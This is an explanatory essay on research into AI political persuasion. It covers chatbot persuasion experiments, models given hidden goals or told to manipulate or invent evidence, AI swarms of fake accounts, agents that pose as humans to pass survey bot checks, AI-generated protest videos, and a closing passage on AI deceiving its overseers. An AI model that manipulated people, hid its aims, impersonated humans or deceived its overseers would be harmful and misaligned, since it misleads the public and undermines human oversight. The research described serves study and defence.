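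The AI Act treats a system as high-risk if its intended purpose is to influence an election or how people vote. A button for polishing posts has no such purpose. Developers of general-purpose models must document how they tested them, but it is unclear whether they must test for slanted editing. Organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public must disclose that an AI produced it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Tsirtsis and colleagues think this duty will rarely apply to platforms.

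They also wrongly describe the Act as not yet in force. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties have been taking effect in stages, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The bans have applied since February 2025, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), but an amendment in July 2026 delayed the duties for high-risk systems, such as election tools, until December 2027.

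According to the Slovenian regulator's page *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, companies whose text-generating systems were already on the market in early August have had to mark the output as AI-generated only since 2 December 2026. But the law firm Paul, Weiss notes in *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* that the rule exempts standard editing and tools that do not substantially alter what the user wrote. It is debatable whether moving a post from 0.70 to 0.97 is a substantial alteration. Even if it is, the mark would show only that an AI had worked on the post, not which way the AI had moved it.

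The paper's legal argument leaves out the Act's ban on harmful manipulation. According to a recital in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, a system can be prohibited because of its effect on behaviour, even if nobody intended that effect, and harm that builds up over time counts. Slow steering seems to fit that description, but the ban requires a material distortion of someone's behaviour and significant harm, and the evidence so far concerns only changes in text.

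Tsirtsis and colleagues also doubt that slanted editing is a "systemic risk", the kind that developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they meet this duty, gives some reason to disagree. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the Code requires developers to assess four risks in every case, including harmful manipulation. The full text, reproduced in Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), also mentions risks to democratic processes and freedom of expression.

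However, the Code counts a risk as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Small models that anyone can download also showed the editing bias, so the bias probably would not count as systemic. The European Partnership for Democracy (2025) adds that the Code's language on democracy is too abstract to act on. So the researchers' conclusion about the AI Act largely holds, though partly for a reason they do not give.

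The DSA comes closer because it requires very large platforms to assess and reduce harmful effects on civic discourse and elections, among other things. A feature that slants explanations of political posts could plausibly have such effects. Tsirtsis and colleagues accept this, but think a court might want proof that the feature changes opinions or votes.

Regulators have not yet tested this point. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into Grok's functions on X, but the risks listed in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* were illegal content, including sexualised images, gender-based violence and harm to well-being. The case was still undecided in early December, when *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reported that none of X's three annual risk assessments had mentioned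 Grok. Vergnolle argues that the law required X to include Grok. If so, X should also have assessed "Explain this post".

The researchers also have doubts about enforcement, and the record so far is mixed. The Commission fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules, and the US government has joined the effort to overturn the fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. But in July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan for complying with the DSA, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). Regulators are also willing to challenge a platform's design. In November the EU told TikTok to change its feed because of a "rabbit hole effect", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). To do the same for an AI that edits or explains posts, regulators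 would need better evidence of its effects on people. One way to get it is through the DSA, which requires very large platforms to give approved researchers access to data for studying systemic risks.

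## Chatbots that argue for a position

A chatbot can make a whole argument and answer each objection as it comes, as well as edit or explain what other people have written. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by having 19 LLMs argue with British adults about 707 political issues. The three experiments, published in *Science* that December, produced 76,977 sets of responses. The July preprint calls these "participants", but some people took part more than once, and the final paper's methods section counts 42,357 individuals.

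Participants rated their agreement with statements about a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged two to ten messages with a chatbot, then rated the statements again. The researchers told the chatbot which side to take. A control group gave the same ratings without a persuasive conversation, because some people change their answers the second time anyway. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, adjusted for their starting ratings. If the persuaded group ends at 60 and the control group at 51, the effect is 9 points.

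The average effect was 9.4 points, after conversations of about nine minutes. Many people could have moved a little, or a few people a lot, so the figure isn't the percentage of people who changed sides.

### Facts, tailoring and training

Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI models persuaded people more through conversation than through a 200-word written argument. Conversation moved people 2.9 points further (41% more) with GPT-4o and 3.6 points further (52% more) with GPT-4.5. When the researchers followed up a month later with people who had talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

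The researchers also varied the models' instructions. Telling a model simply to be as persuasive as possible produced an effect of 8.3 points, while telling it to supply facts and evidence produced 10.6 points, or 27% more. Appealing to the person's moral values was less effective than the plain instruction, as was "deep canvassing", in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views. Across the instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

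Tailoring the argument to the person made little difference. Some models received the participant's starting opinion and their reasons for it, and some also received details such as age, education and party. This added 0.43 points on average (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method of tailoring added more than one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In its smaller studies, interactive messages had no clear advantage either.

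These results weaken Norbert Wiener's reassurance that differences between people would protect a society from a governing machine. If much the same arguments move most people, a persuader doesn't need to know them individually. But even an untailored chatbot responds to what the person has just said, so the experiments tested only the value of extra personal data.

Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. The further training a company gave a model after that could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers believe are the same size, differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points.

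The researchers also built a tool to make models more persuasive. They trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict, partway through a conversation, how much the participant's opinion would have changed by the end. This kind of program is called a reward model. Each time a new participant sent a message, the arguing chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest.

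This raised the persuasiveness of two freely available Llama models by 2.3 points, from a base of 7.3. The smaller one went from about 6 points to 9, matching the older version of GPT-4o, so a group with modest resources could use the method to catch up with some commercial models. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points, perhaps because their draft replies were too similar for the choice to matter much.

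### Voters and newer models

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with a chatbot that backed one of the two leading candidates during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The abstract reports larger effects on candidate preference than researchers usually find from video adverts. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the chatbots moved people towards the candidate they had initially liked less, even in the contest between Trump and Kamala Harris. About a third of the effect lasted more than a month, according to a published summary of the paper.

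In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared chatbots with campaign adverts more directly. They tested seven models from 2025 on 19,145 people. A conversation raised support for making illegal immigrants eligible for in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, and a campaign video raised it by 13.5. (These figures are shares of people, so they are not comparable with points on the British scale.) Chatbots raised opposition to a higher minimum wage by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an advert from an earlier study. The adverts lasted no more than a minute and the conversations took seven turns, so part of the chatbots' advantage may come from holding people's attention for longer.

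Their results also cast doubt on the idea that chatbots persuade through facts. They reused the British study's instruction to supply facts and found no overall benefit. The instruction seemed to raise Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 points to 20.3, but it cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. Lin and colleagues had supported the idea by showing that a chatbot persuaded less when it was forbidden to use facts, but Chen and colleagues object that such a ban may make a model worse at arguing in general. Facts and persuasion were strongly linked among the models in the British study, but the link may not hold for later models.

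### The cost in accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues used an LLM with web search to check 466,769 claims from the conversations in their study. On a sample of claims, its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers, with a correlation of 0.84. The LLM rated 81% of the claims accurate. However, most of the methods that made chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate. The table shows the change each method produced, in percentage points.

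| Method | Persuasion | Share of claims judged accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Company's later training of GPT-4o | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Instruction to supply facts | +2.3 (all models) | −16 (newer GPT-4o) |
| Reward model, on Llama | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training Llama to imitate successful conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Telling the larger Llama model to make up facts | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

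The last row suggests that the falsehoods were a by-product of persuasion and did not cause it. This is a weak test, because the instruction to invent facts barely increased the number of false claims. Comparing all the conditions gives better evidence. Among conditions with the same number of claims, those with more false claims were no more persuasive. A model that has to produce many supporting claims seems to run out of true ones.

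Combining the most effective model, instruction and training raised the estimated effect to 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start. These estimates come from the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be the most persuasive. The chatbots made an average of 22.5 checkable claims per conversation in this group, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

The errors may also favour one side. In a commentary on Lin and colleagues' experiments, quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn of models "spreading uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful". If a model has more true information about one candidate than about the other, two campaigns could give it the same instructions to be honest and get different amounts of misinformation.

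### Acting on what the chatbot said

The results so far all concern opinions, but Akbulut and colleagues also asked people to make commitments, some of them with money. They tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, in conversations about public policy, investments and health supplements. They gave two versions of the model a hidden goal, such as promoting the riskier of two funds, and instructed one not to deceive and the other to use manipulative tactics. The comparison group read cards that also favoured one side, so the experiment measured what the AI added to ordinary one-sided information.

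When participants decided what to do with a bonus they expected to receive, they did not know that the charities, funds and supplements were fictitious. These percentages come from the study's counts. "Changed sides" includes only people who began on the opposite side from the cards or the AI.

| | One-sided cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
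| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated from bonus | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: invested bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: spent bonus on a supplement | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The AI had its largest effects in finance. In policy, it changed opinions and won more signatures, but the difference in donations could be due to chance. In health, only the version told to manipulate changed more minds than the cards did, and neither version significantly changed what people did with their money. One reason may be that the health cards were unusually persuasive. They were written as focus group reviews, while the finance cards gave analysts' views. Participants also found the health chatbot more repetitive and less knowledgeable, possibly because of Gemini's safety training on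 medical subjects.

Results from India differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants were more willing to sign, donate or buy in the policy and health tasks, but fewer became more convinced of a view they already held. These comparisons combine people who talked to the AI with people who read the cards, so they don't show whether the AI had more influence in one country than in another.

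### Why more manipulation did not mean more success

In the policy conversations, the model told to manipulate used at least one of eight manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% for the model with only a hidden goal. The tactics included appealing to fear or guilt, blaming an out-group, and casting doubt on other sources of information. Yet the two versions were about equally successful at changing opinions on policy.

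One explanation is that some tactics persuaded people and others put them off. People were less likely to side with the AI after it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so after it maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources. These are correlations, and the model could have turned to guilt because someone was already resisting. Another LLM identified the tactics, and it matched human raters only 57% of the time on a set of deliberately difficult examples.

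Both versions also had a goal to argue for and the same material to use. If ordinary argument did most of the persuading, extra pressure would add little. Anyone testing a model before release therefore cannot measure its influence by counting manipulative phrases, and a persuasive model may not look manipulative.

### Mobilising people who already agree

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether talking to a chatbot made people more likely to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. The 14,779 British participants talked to models including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. To sign, they had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the organisation. The conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage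 points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

The conditions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The instruction to supply facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions and the worst at getting people to sign, though it still raised the signing rate by 16.2 points. Asking people to plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points. The researchers compared only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, so they could have missed a modest link between changing opinions and changing behaviour.

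The chatbots changed opinions mainly among people who did not support the petition, but they changed behaviour mainly among people who already supported it. An AI could therefore get people to act without changing anyone's opinion, by prompting those who already agree but had not planned to do anything, much as Facebook's election reminders did. However, signing a petition takes little effort, and these participants were asked to sign as soon as the conversation ended, so the result doesn't show that a chatbot could get them to join a march, let alone a riot.

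### Conspiracy theories, for and against

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* that conversations with a chatbot lowered belief in conspiracy theories, and that the change lasted. This surprised people who thought that evidence could not change believers' minds.

The method also works on new theories. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) describes experiments in the days after the attempt on Trump's life in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The first had 472 participants and the second 1,042, all of whom held conspiratorial views about the event. Those who discussed these views with a chatbot ended up believing them less than those who talked to a chatbot about something else or read a fact sheet. This is encouraging for anyone trying to stop a false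 story early, but the method depends on believers being willing to discuss the story.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked whether the same method could do the reverse. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot then argued for or against it. The researchers chose undecided people to compare the two directions fairly, so the results may not apply to firm believers or sceptics. An automated check rated about nine in ten of the theories false.

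A version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed raised belief in the theory by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for it, and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The standard version, with safeguards, was almost as persuasive in both directions. On average, the chatbot was about as persuasive arguing for the false theory as arguing against it. Participants rated the chatbot that promoted the theory as more informative and its arguments as stronger. However, large changes in belief were more common when the chatbot argued against the theory, with 16% of people moving at least 40 points, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

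When the researchers added an instruction telling GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, its ability to promote conspiracy theories fell by about two thirds, to 4.6 points, while its ability to argue against them hardly changed. In about 15% of conversations it no longer argued for the theory, and often argued against it instead. But the effect did not disappear, because a chatbot can still mislead people by choosing which true facts to present.

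When newer models were told to promote the theory and allowed to invent evidence, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. Claude had the largest effect even though a smaller share of its claims were false (about 41%, compared with 82% for Grok and 89% for Gemini).

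Correction reversed the new beliefs. After the first experiment, participants had a second chatbot conversation, which disclosed that the AI had misled them and rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. However, this correction came immediately and addressed the specific false claims each person had heard. A public correction would normally come later and reach only some of the people who had heard the story.

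People were also more careful about what they would share than about what they believed. Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about their theory and say how likely they would be to publish it. Conversations against the theory reduced the proportion who would publish a post supporting it by 23.9 percentage points. Conversations in favour raised that proportion by less than 9 points with any model, and the increase could be due to chance. Nobody published the posts, so this is evidence only about intentions. It suggests that privately persuading someone of a false story may not be enough to make them spread it.

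### Argument or manipulation?

Giving people facts to weigh is normally rational persuasion. But when Hackenburg and colleagues told the newer GPT-4o to supply facts, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and almost four in ten were inaccurate. Few people could check that many claims during a short chat, so they were responding to the appearance of evidence as much as to the evidence. Lisa Argyle argues in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary for *Science*, that persuasion serves democracy only if people can consider reliable information about many positions.

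Intent still matters. A chatbot that makes a one-sided case from true and relevant facts is doing what a barrister does, and if that were manipulation, most political speech would be too. Instructing it to invent evidence is deception. It is harder to judge an operator who asks only for persuasion and gets falsehoods as a by-product. This might be an honest mistake the first time, but an operator who has seen the accuracy figures and carries on is knowingly misrepresenting the facts, even without choosing any particular lie.

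The AI in Lin and colleagues' experiments persuaded participants even though, according to Nature Asia, they knew it would try. More specific warnings may help. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. Some saw on-screen warnings that labelled its manipulative tactics and revealed its aim as they talked. Their beliefs shifted 78% less towards that aim than those of people who saw no warnings. But the researchers had built both the chatbot and the warning system. Detecting the hidden aim of an unfamiliar commercial chatbot would be much harder.

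### Eight weeks of ordinary use

Almost all of these experiments paid people to discuss a subject the researchers had chosen. Outside a study, most people do not ask a chatbot to change their minds about issues such as the minimum wage, so these results may not show how much chatbots influence people who use them for their own purposes.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot service similar to commercial ones and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three US states to use it. After four weeks of normal use, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. They told it to do this in passing, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject came up naturally. They chose basic income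 because few Americans have firm views on it and because it is easy to work into conversations about jobs or money.

After eight weeks, opinions had moved 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, an effect barely distinguishable from zero. Some of the people who had used the normal chatbot then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, and their opinions moved by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the estimated effects were 1 percentage point for the eight weeks (−1.6 to 3.7) and 21 points for the single conversation (16.9 to 24.9). The researchers measured the second effect immediately after the conversation, so some of it would have faded. If it faded as quickly as GPT-4o's effect in the British study, it would still be about four times the eight-week effect a month later.

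The effect was small partly because many participants never saw the chatbot mention basic income, and partly because a passing remark is much weaker than an argument. After five weeks, only a third of participants had seen a mention. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the service, but 40% never saw one. Low exposure can't be the whole explanation, because even if the entire effect fell on the 60% who did see a mention, it would average only about 0.06 standard deviations for them.

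A more forceful chatbot would be easier to notice. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and the behaviour became public. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to persuade openly to have much effect, and that doing so would invite regulation and drive users away.

That conclusion is strongest for subjects the chatbot has to raise itself. In a side experiment, the researchers paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had secret instructions to present it favourably to some users and even-handedly to the rest. The favourable version shifted opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. A company that slanted its answers to questions people already ask, such as those about a candidate or a vaccine, might get results closer to these. X's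 feed algorithm, which shows people posts without their asking a question, shifted an index of political opinions by 0.12 in about seven weeks, although the two studies measured different opinions.

Few of these experiments included an opponent. In an election, both sides could use chatbots, and people would also hear from friends, journalists and campaigns. Rival efforts of similar strength might largely cancel out but still leave voters with more false claims from both sides. They would be less likely to cancel out if one company's chatbot dominated. If 30 million adults in a country used it and the estimate of 1 percentage point were correct, 300,000 people would change their position on a policy, and a rival chatbot could win them back only if they used it too.

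## Fake people and fake crowds run by AI

An AI that poses as many people can persuade by making a view seem common, while a single chatbot has to rely on arguments. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) warns that AI could create this impression faster and more cheaply than human operators have. The article appeared in *Science* in January, and its 22 authors include Nick Bostrom and the journalist Maria Ressa. It is a policy argument and reports no experiment of its own, so each step needs checking against other evidence.

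### How a swarm would work

The older method is the botnet, a group of accounts that repeatedly post the same material until a platform's algorithm treats it as popular. Platforms catch botnets by looking for accounts that behave too much alike, because unrelated people rarely post the same sentence in the same minute.

A malicious swarm, as Schroeder and colleagues define it, would not have this weakness. It is a set of AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal over many steps. Each agent has a lasting identity and a memory. The agents share a goal but vary their tone and wording, and they adjust to the replies they get. They need little human supervision and can operate on several platforms.

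The agents would first map who follows whom and pick out communities that seem open to the operator's message. They would join these communities and win followers by posting things members like. Then they would introduce the message, worded to suit each group, and like one another's posts. They would compare responses to different versions and spread the ones that worked best. Members would see many apparently unconnected people agreeing, including some from opposing political camps. Since people take cues from what others seem to think, some would change their views and pass the message on to friends.

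A fake crowd's influence depends on its members seeming independent. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and anyone who looks into it gets it right 60% of the time. If ten people look into it separately and all say it is true, the odds that they are right are about 58 to 1 (1.5 to the tenth power). If one honest operator looked into it and wrote all ten opinions, the odds are only 1.5 to 1. A reader who mistakes the second case for the first will be far too confident. This is deception even if every post is accurate, because the reader falsely believes that many people hold the view.

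Parts of this have already happened. Schroeder and colleagues point to deepfakes (convincing AI-made fakes of real people) in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. They also cite the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that AI companies will collect the articles as training data.

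In September 2026 the German research centre CeMAS described 47 YouTube channels with AI-generated presenters. *Diese Expert:innen gibt es nicht* (Wannenmacher, 2026) reports that the channels' videos had millions of views and made it look as if many experts shared similar political opinions. But presenters in a video are much simpler than agents that join a community and answer its members.

The rest is a forecast. Schroeder and colleagues give no example of a complete swarm on a live platform and call the harms they describe "conditional claims". In the preprint, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) wrote that a swarm might create the illusion of majority agreement "within days", but the published version is more cautious and gives no timescale.

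Their main historical example is the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that used fake accounts to target American Twitter users in 2016. Just 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI removes the limits of human labour, which made such operations expensive and slow to adapt. But making posts cheaper does not by itself widen their audience, so the argument depends heavily on AI agents being able to join real communities and win followers there. This is one of the steps with the least evidence from live platforms.

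Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to counter swarms by searching continuously for suspicious coordination, under outside audit, and by offering users optional warnings on posts that probably come from a swarm. They also propose ways for people to prove they are human while staying anonymous, an international network to verify incidents, and measures to make fake engagement less profitable. Most of these measures rely on how accounts behave, so nobody has to judge whether a post is true. However, real grassroots campaigns also produce sudden bursts of similar posts, so a detector could mistake one for a swarm. The researchers aim to make swarms harder and more expensive to run, and do not expect to stop them all.

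### An agent that answers surveys

There is better evidence that an AI can keep up a false identity. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an agent that fills in online surveys while posing as a person. The agent gives each persona an age, sex, race, income, education, home state and party. An LLM, OpenAI's o4-mini, then chooses answers that fit the persona and the answers already given. The agent pauses for a realistic reading time, moves the mouse as a person would, and types one key at a time, with mistakes and corrections.

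The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, questions meant to catch bots and careless people. On a separate question, humans were supposed to type 17 and LLMs the first five digits of pi, and the agent typed 17 every time. One persona, an 88-year-old grandmother, reported three children but no time spent at children's sports, because her children were grown. The agent was less convincing on general knowledge. It identified about 75% of US state capitals, which Westwood considers unrealistically high for a typical person, although personas who had not finished high school identified only 30%.

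Politicians and journalists use polls to judge what the public wants. Westwood reports that the agent can also skew a poll's results when instructed to. An operator could use this to fake a public consensus without persuading any voters.

In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that completing one survey is much easier than lasting on a survey company's panel, where the company can check each member's device, account history and behaviour across many surveys. They also complain that Westwood has not released the code. One of them works for the survey company Prolific and another used to advise it, and the journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their letter. The objection is still reasonable, and later evidence partly supports it.

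That evidence comes from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They first gave 12 tests to 211 people in person, to find out which ones humans fail. Five tests were useful, and the best examined typing patterns. Another hid instructions in transparent text that only a machine would read. They then ran the survey on seven online platforms and counted anyone who failed any of the five tests as a possible AI.

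| Who took the survey | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Four other platforms | 8.6% to 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 19.6% |
| CloudResearch's standard panel (MTurk) | 41.0% |
| AI agents whose designers had not seen the tests | 100% |

Some of the online failures may have come from people who pasted in text or looked up answers. Even so, suspect responses can change a survey's result. On the MTurk panel, the average rating of how ethical it is to use AI to fill in surveys was 2.33, compared with 0.86 among people tested in person. When Zhang and colleagues removed the suspect responses, the MTurk average fell to 1.22, no longer significantly different from the in-person figure.

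The researchers also strengthened Westwood's instructions, and the tests still caught every agent that worked without human help. Only an agent whose designer knew the tests and could practise on them was never caught. It took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a human, and cost $6.23 to run, when participants earned $1. (Its designer did not try to beat one of the five tests, reCAPTCHA, so that result covers the other four.)

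Zhang and colleagues conclude that such an agent is too slow and expensive to make money from surveys. That would deter a fraudster but might not deter a government or a campaign. At that price, 1,000 false responses would cost about $6,200. The operator would still need to get the accounts onto a panel and find out which tests it used, so keeping the tests secret and changing them protects surveys better than the price does.

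### Protests that never took place

On 24 September 2026, Euronews' *Wave of AI videos showing far-right protests in Europe spreads online* (2026) described many AI-generated protest videos on TikTok. Wannenmacher (2026) summarises the investigation in *KI-Videos auf TikTok*. The videos had appeared over four months and supposedly came from Germany, France, Italy, Ireland, Portugal and the United Kingdom. Some had more than 300,000 views, and many commenters thought they were real. According to Euronews, none of the protests had taken place.

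Nearly all the videos followed the same pattern. A reporter held a microphone with a real broadcaster's logo in front of thousands of people waving flags. The crowd was angry about "the state of the country", but nobody said what it wanted. Captions carried slogans and the names of political parties, and the video ended by asking viewers to comment, such as by naming their city. In a Portuguese example, the reporter appeared to work for the public broadcaster RTP, but RTP told Euronews that she did not. The same video showed a building where the river Tagus should be, a mistake that probably only someone who knew Lisbon would notice.

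Several German videos included messages supporting the far-right party AfD, but Euronews gave no evidence that any party was behind them, and nobody knows who made them. TikTok had labelled the videos as AI-generated. Wannenmacher points out that the labels may not help much, because a viewer could assume the protest was real and someone had used AI only to recreate it.

The practice began before September and has continued since. Lead Stories' *Prebunk* (2026) described British versions in July, with fake news captions and arrows pointing to the "like" and "share" buttons. On 27 November, Full Fact's *AI-generated protest video shared thousands of times online* (2026) covered another, in which marchers carried Union Jacks and St George's flags. Crowds can also be faked without AI. In February 2025, Euronews (2025) found that a video of a supposed march for the AfD seemed to use real footage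 of a Hamburg protest against the far right.

Many of the people who make these videos want money. The Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es tracked 550 TikTok accounts that had posted more than 5,800 AI-generated protest videos about 18 countries. The videos had over 89 million views in total, or about 15,000 each, according to its report *TikTok is financing polarization in Europe and elsewhere* (2026). The owners build up a following and then sell the account, or collect payments from TikTok's rewards programme. Maldita.es' *TikTok polarization industry* (2026) reports that the accounts supported causes as different as freedom in Iran and the Palestinians. The videos may give viewers a false idea of public opinion even if the makers had no political aim.

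DFRLab's *TikTok accounts use AI-generated videos to incite anti-government protests in Moldova* (2026) describes at least 25 accounts that spread AI-generated scenes of angry crowds and called on people to demonstrate against the government on 25 March. Some accounts produced the videos and others amplified them. Local influencers who had previously taken pro-Russian positions then repeated the call to much larger audiences. Some videos got hundreds of thousands of views, and most of the protest videos carried no AI label. One new account, posting mainly in Russian, got more than 140,000 views in a week.

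No protest was recorded anywhere in Moldova on the day. The police had warned that nobody had registered a demonstration and that the posts might be part of an effort to destabilise the country, and press reports had exposed some of the accounts. The warning and the reports may have kept people at home, or perhaps few had intended to come. DFRLab suggests that the date may have been a test of whether the network could mobilise people. If so, the test failed, but the accounts kept posting.

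### The case for doubt

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, argue that people have greatly overestimated AI's effect on elections. Nearly half the world's population could vote in the elections of 2023 and 2024, and many commentators had predicted chaos. Simon and Altay conclude that AI mattered much less than older influences, such as politicians' willingness to lie. They give three main reasons to expect this to continue.

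Mass persuasion rarely works. Campaigns spent $1.35 billion on Google and Meta adverts alone in the 2024 US presidential election. Yet when the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising, the average effect on people's choice of candidate in general elections was zero. In another experiment, about 1.7 million persuadable voters were shown an average of 754 adverts each over eight months, with minimal effect. People come to an election with loyalties, interests and friends, and they tend to trust their own judgement over what others tell them. They are also good at recognising false news. In a review covering more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, people were more likely to doubt true news than to believe false news.

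The second obstacle is getting attention, because voters already receive more political messages than they can read. Most people get their news from a few sources they trust, and AI cannot easily make them trust an unknown account. A shaky phone video shared by the BBC will have more impact than a polished one from a stranger. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* similarly argues that AI has made misinformation easier to create but not to distribute.

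Finally, Simon and Altay argue that demand limits the spread of falsehood more than supply does. The few people who read a lot of misinformation seek it out because it suits what they already think. They have always had plenty, since anyone can put a false caption on an old photograph. Making more of it, or making it more realistic, will not give everyone else a reason to want it. Simon and Altay add that worrying about AI may distract from more serious threats to elections, such as stopping people from voting and intimidating election officials.

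### How the case holds up in 2026

The argument about attention now looks weaker than the other two. TikTok's algorithm regularly shows people videos from accounts they have never heard of, so a stranger can be seen without a trusted name or an advertising budget. The 550 accounts that Maldita.es tracked got their 89 million views partly because the algorithm favours emotional content. A swarm could also supply some of its own early likes and comments. But a view may last only a few seconds, and the total does not show how many different people watched or what they believed afterwards.

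Newer evidence on persuasion is mixed. Chatbots have outperformed campaign adverts in direct comparisons, but the people in those studies had agreed to a conversation. When a chatbot inserted arguments into its answers during eight weeks of ordinary use, people's opinions barely changed. An account in a swarm would usually be more like that chatbot, because most readers would see only a passing remark. However, the experiment used a single chatbot, whereas a swarm is supposed to persuade through the number of accounts. A better test would show some people one account expressing a view and others a hundred that appear to be independent, then compare their opinions some weeks later.

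The protest videos fit the argument about demand, since they appeal to people who are already angry about subjects such as migration. But a false consensus could lead people to act without changing their views, by making them think they are a majority. Some people will join a protest only if they expect many others to be there. Simon and Altay were writing mainly about votes, where a small group makes little difference, but a few hundred people can harass an official or start a riot.

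Moldova is the most direct test of that possibility among these cases, and it supports the sceptics' view. But it is only one campaign, and its fake crowds called people to a protest that no obvious event had prompted.

The sceptics' evidence from 2024 is also of little use for judging swarms, because that year's AI agents were much less able to run accounts for long without help. Simon and Altay accept that the tools will improve, but they expect people to keep protecting themselves as they always have, by checking who is speaking and punishing known liars. Those habits work less well against a new persona with no reputation to lose, particularly if a hundred others seem to vouch for it. For now, the sceptics have the stronger case about election results, but the effect of a large, convincing swarm is still unknown.

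### When nobody asks for manipulation

In all these cases, a person wanted the fake accounts or videos. The International AI Safety Report also considers loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Manipulation is part of this concern because a system that could deceive or persuade the people overseeing it would be harder to correct or switch off. According to the report, AI systems in early 2026 did not yet have the abilities needed for loss of control, but they were improving in relevant areas.

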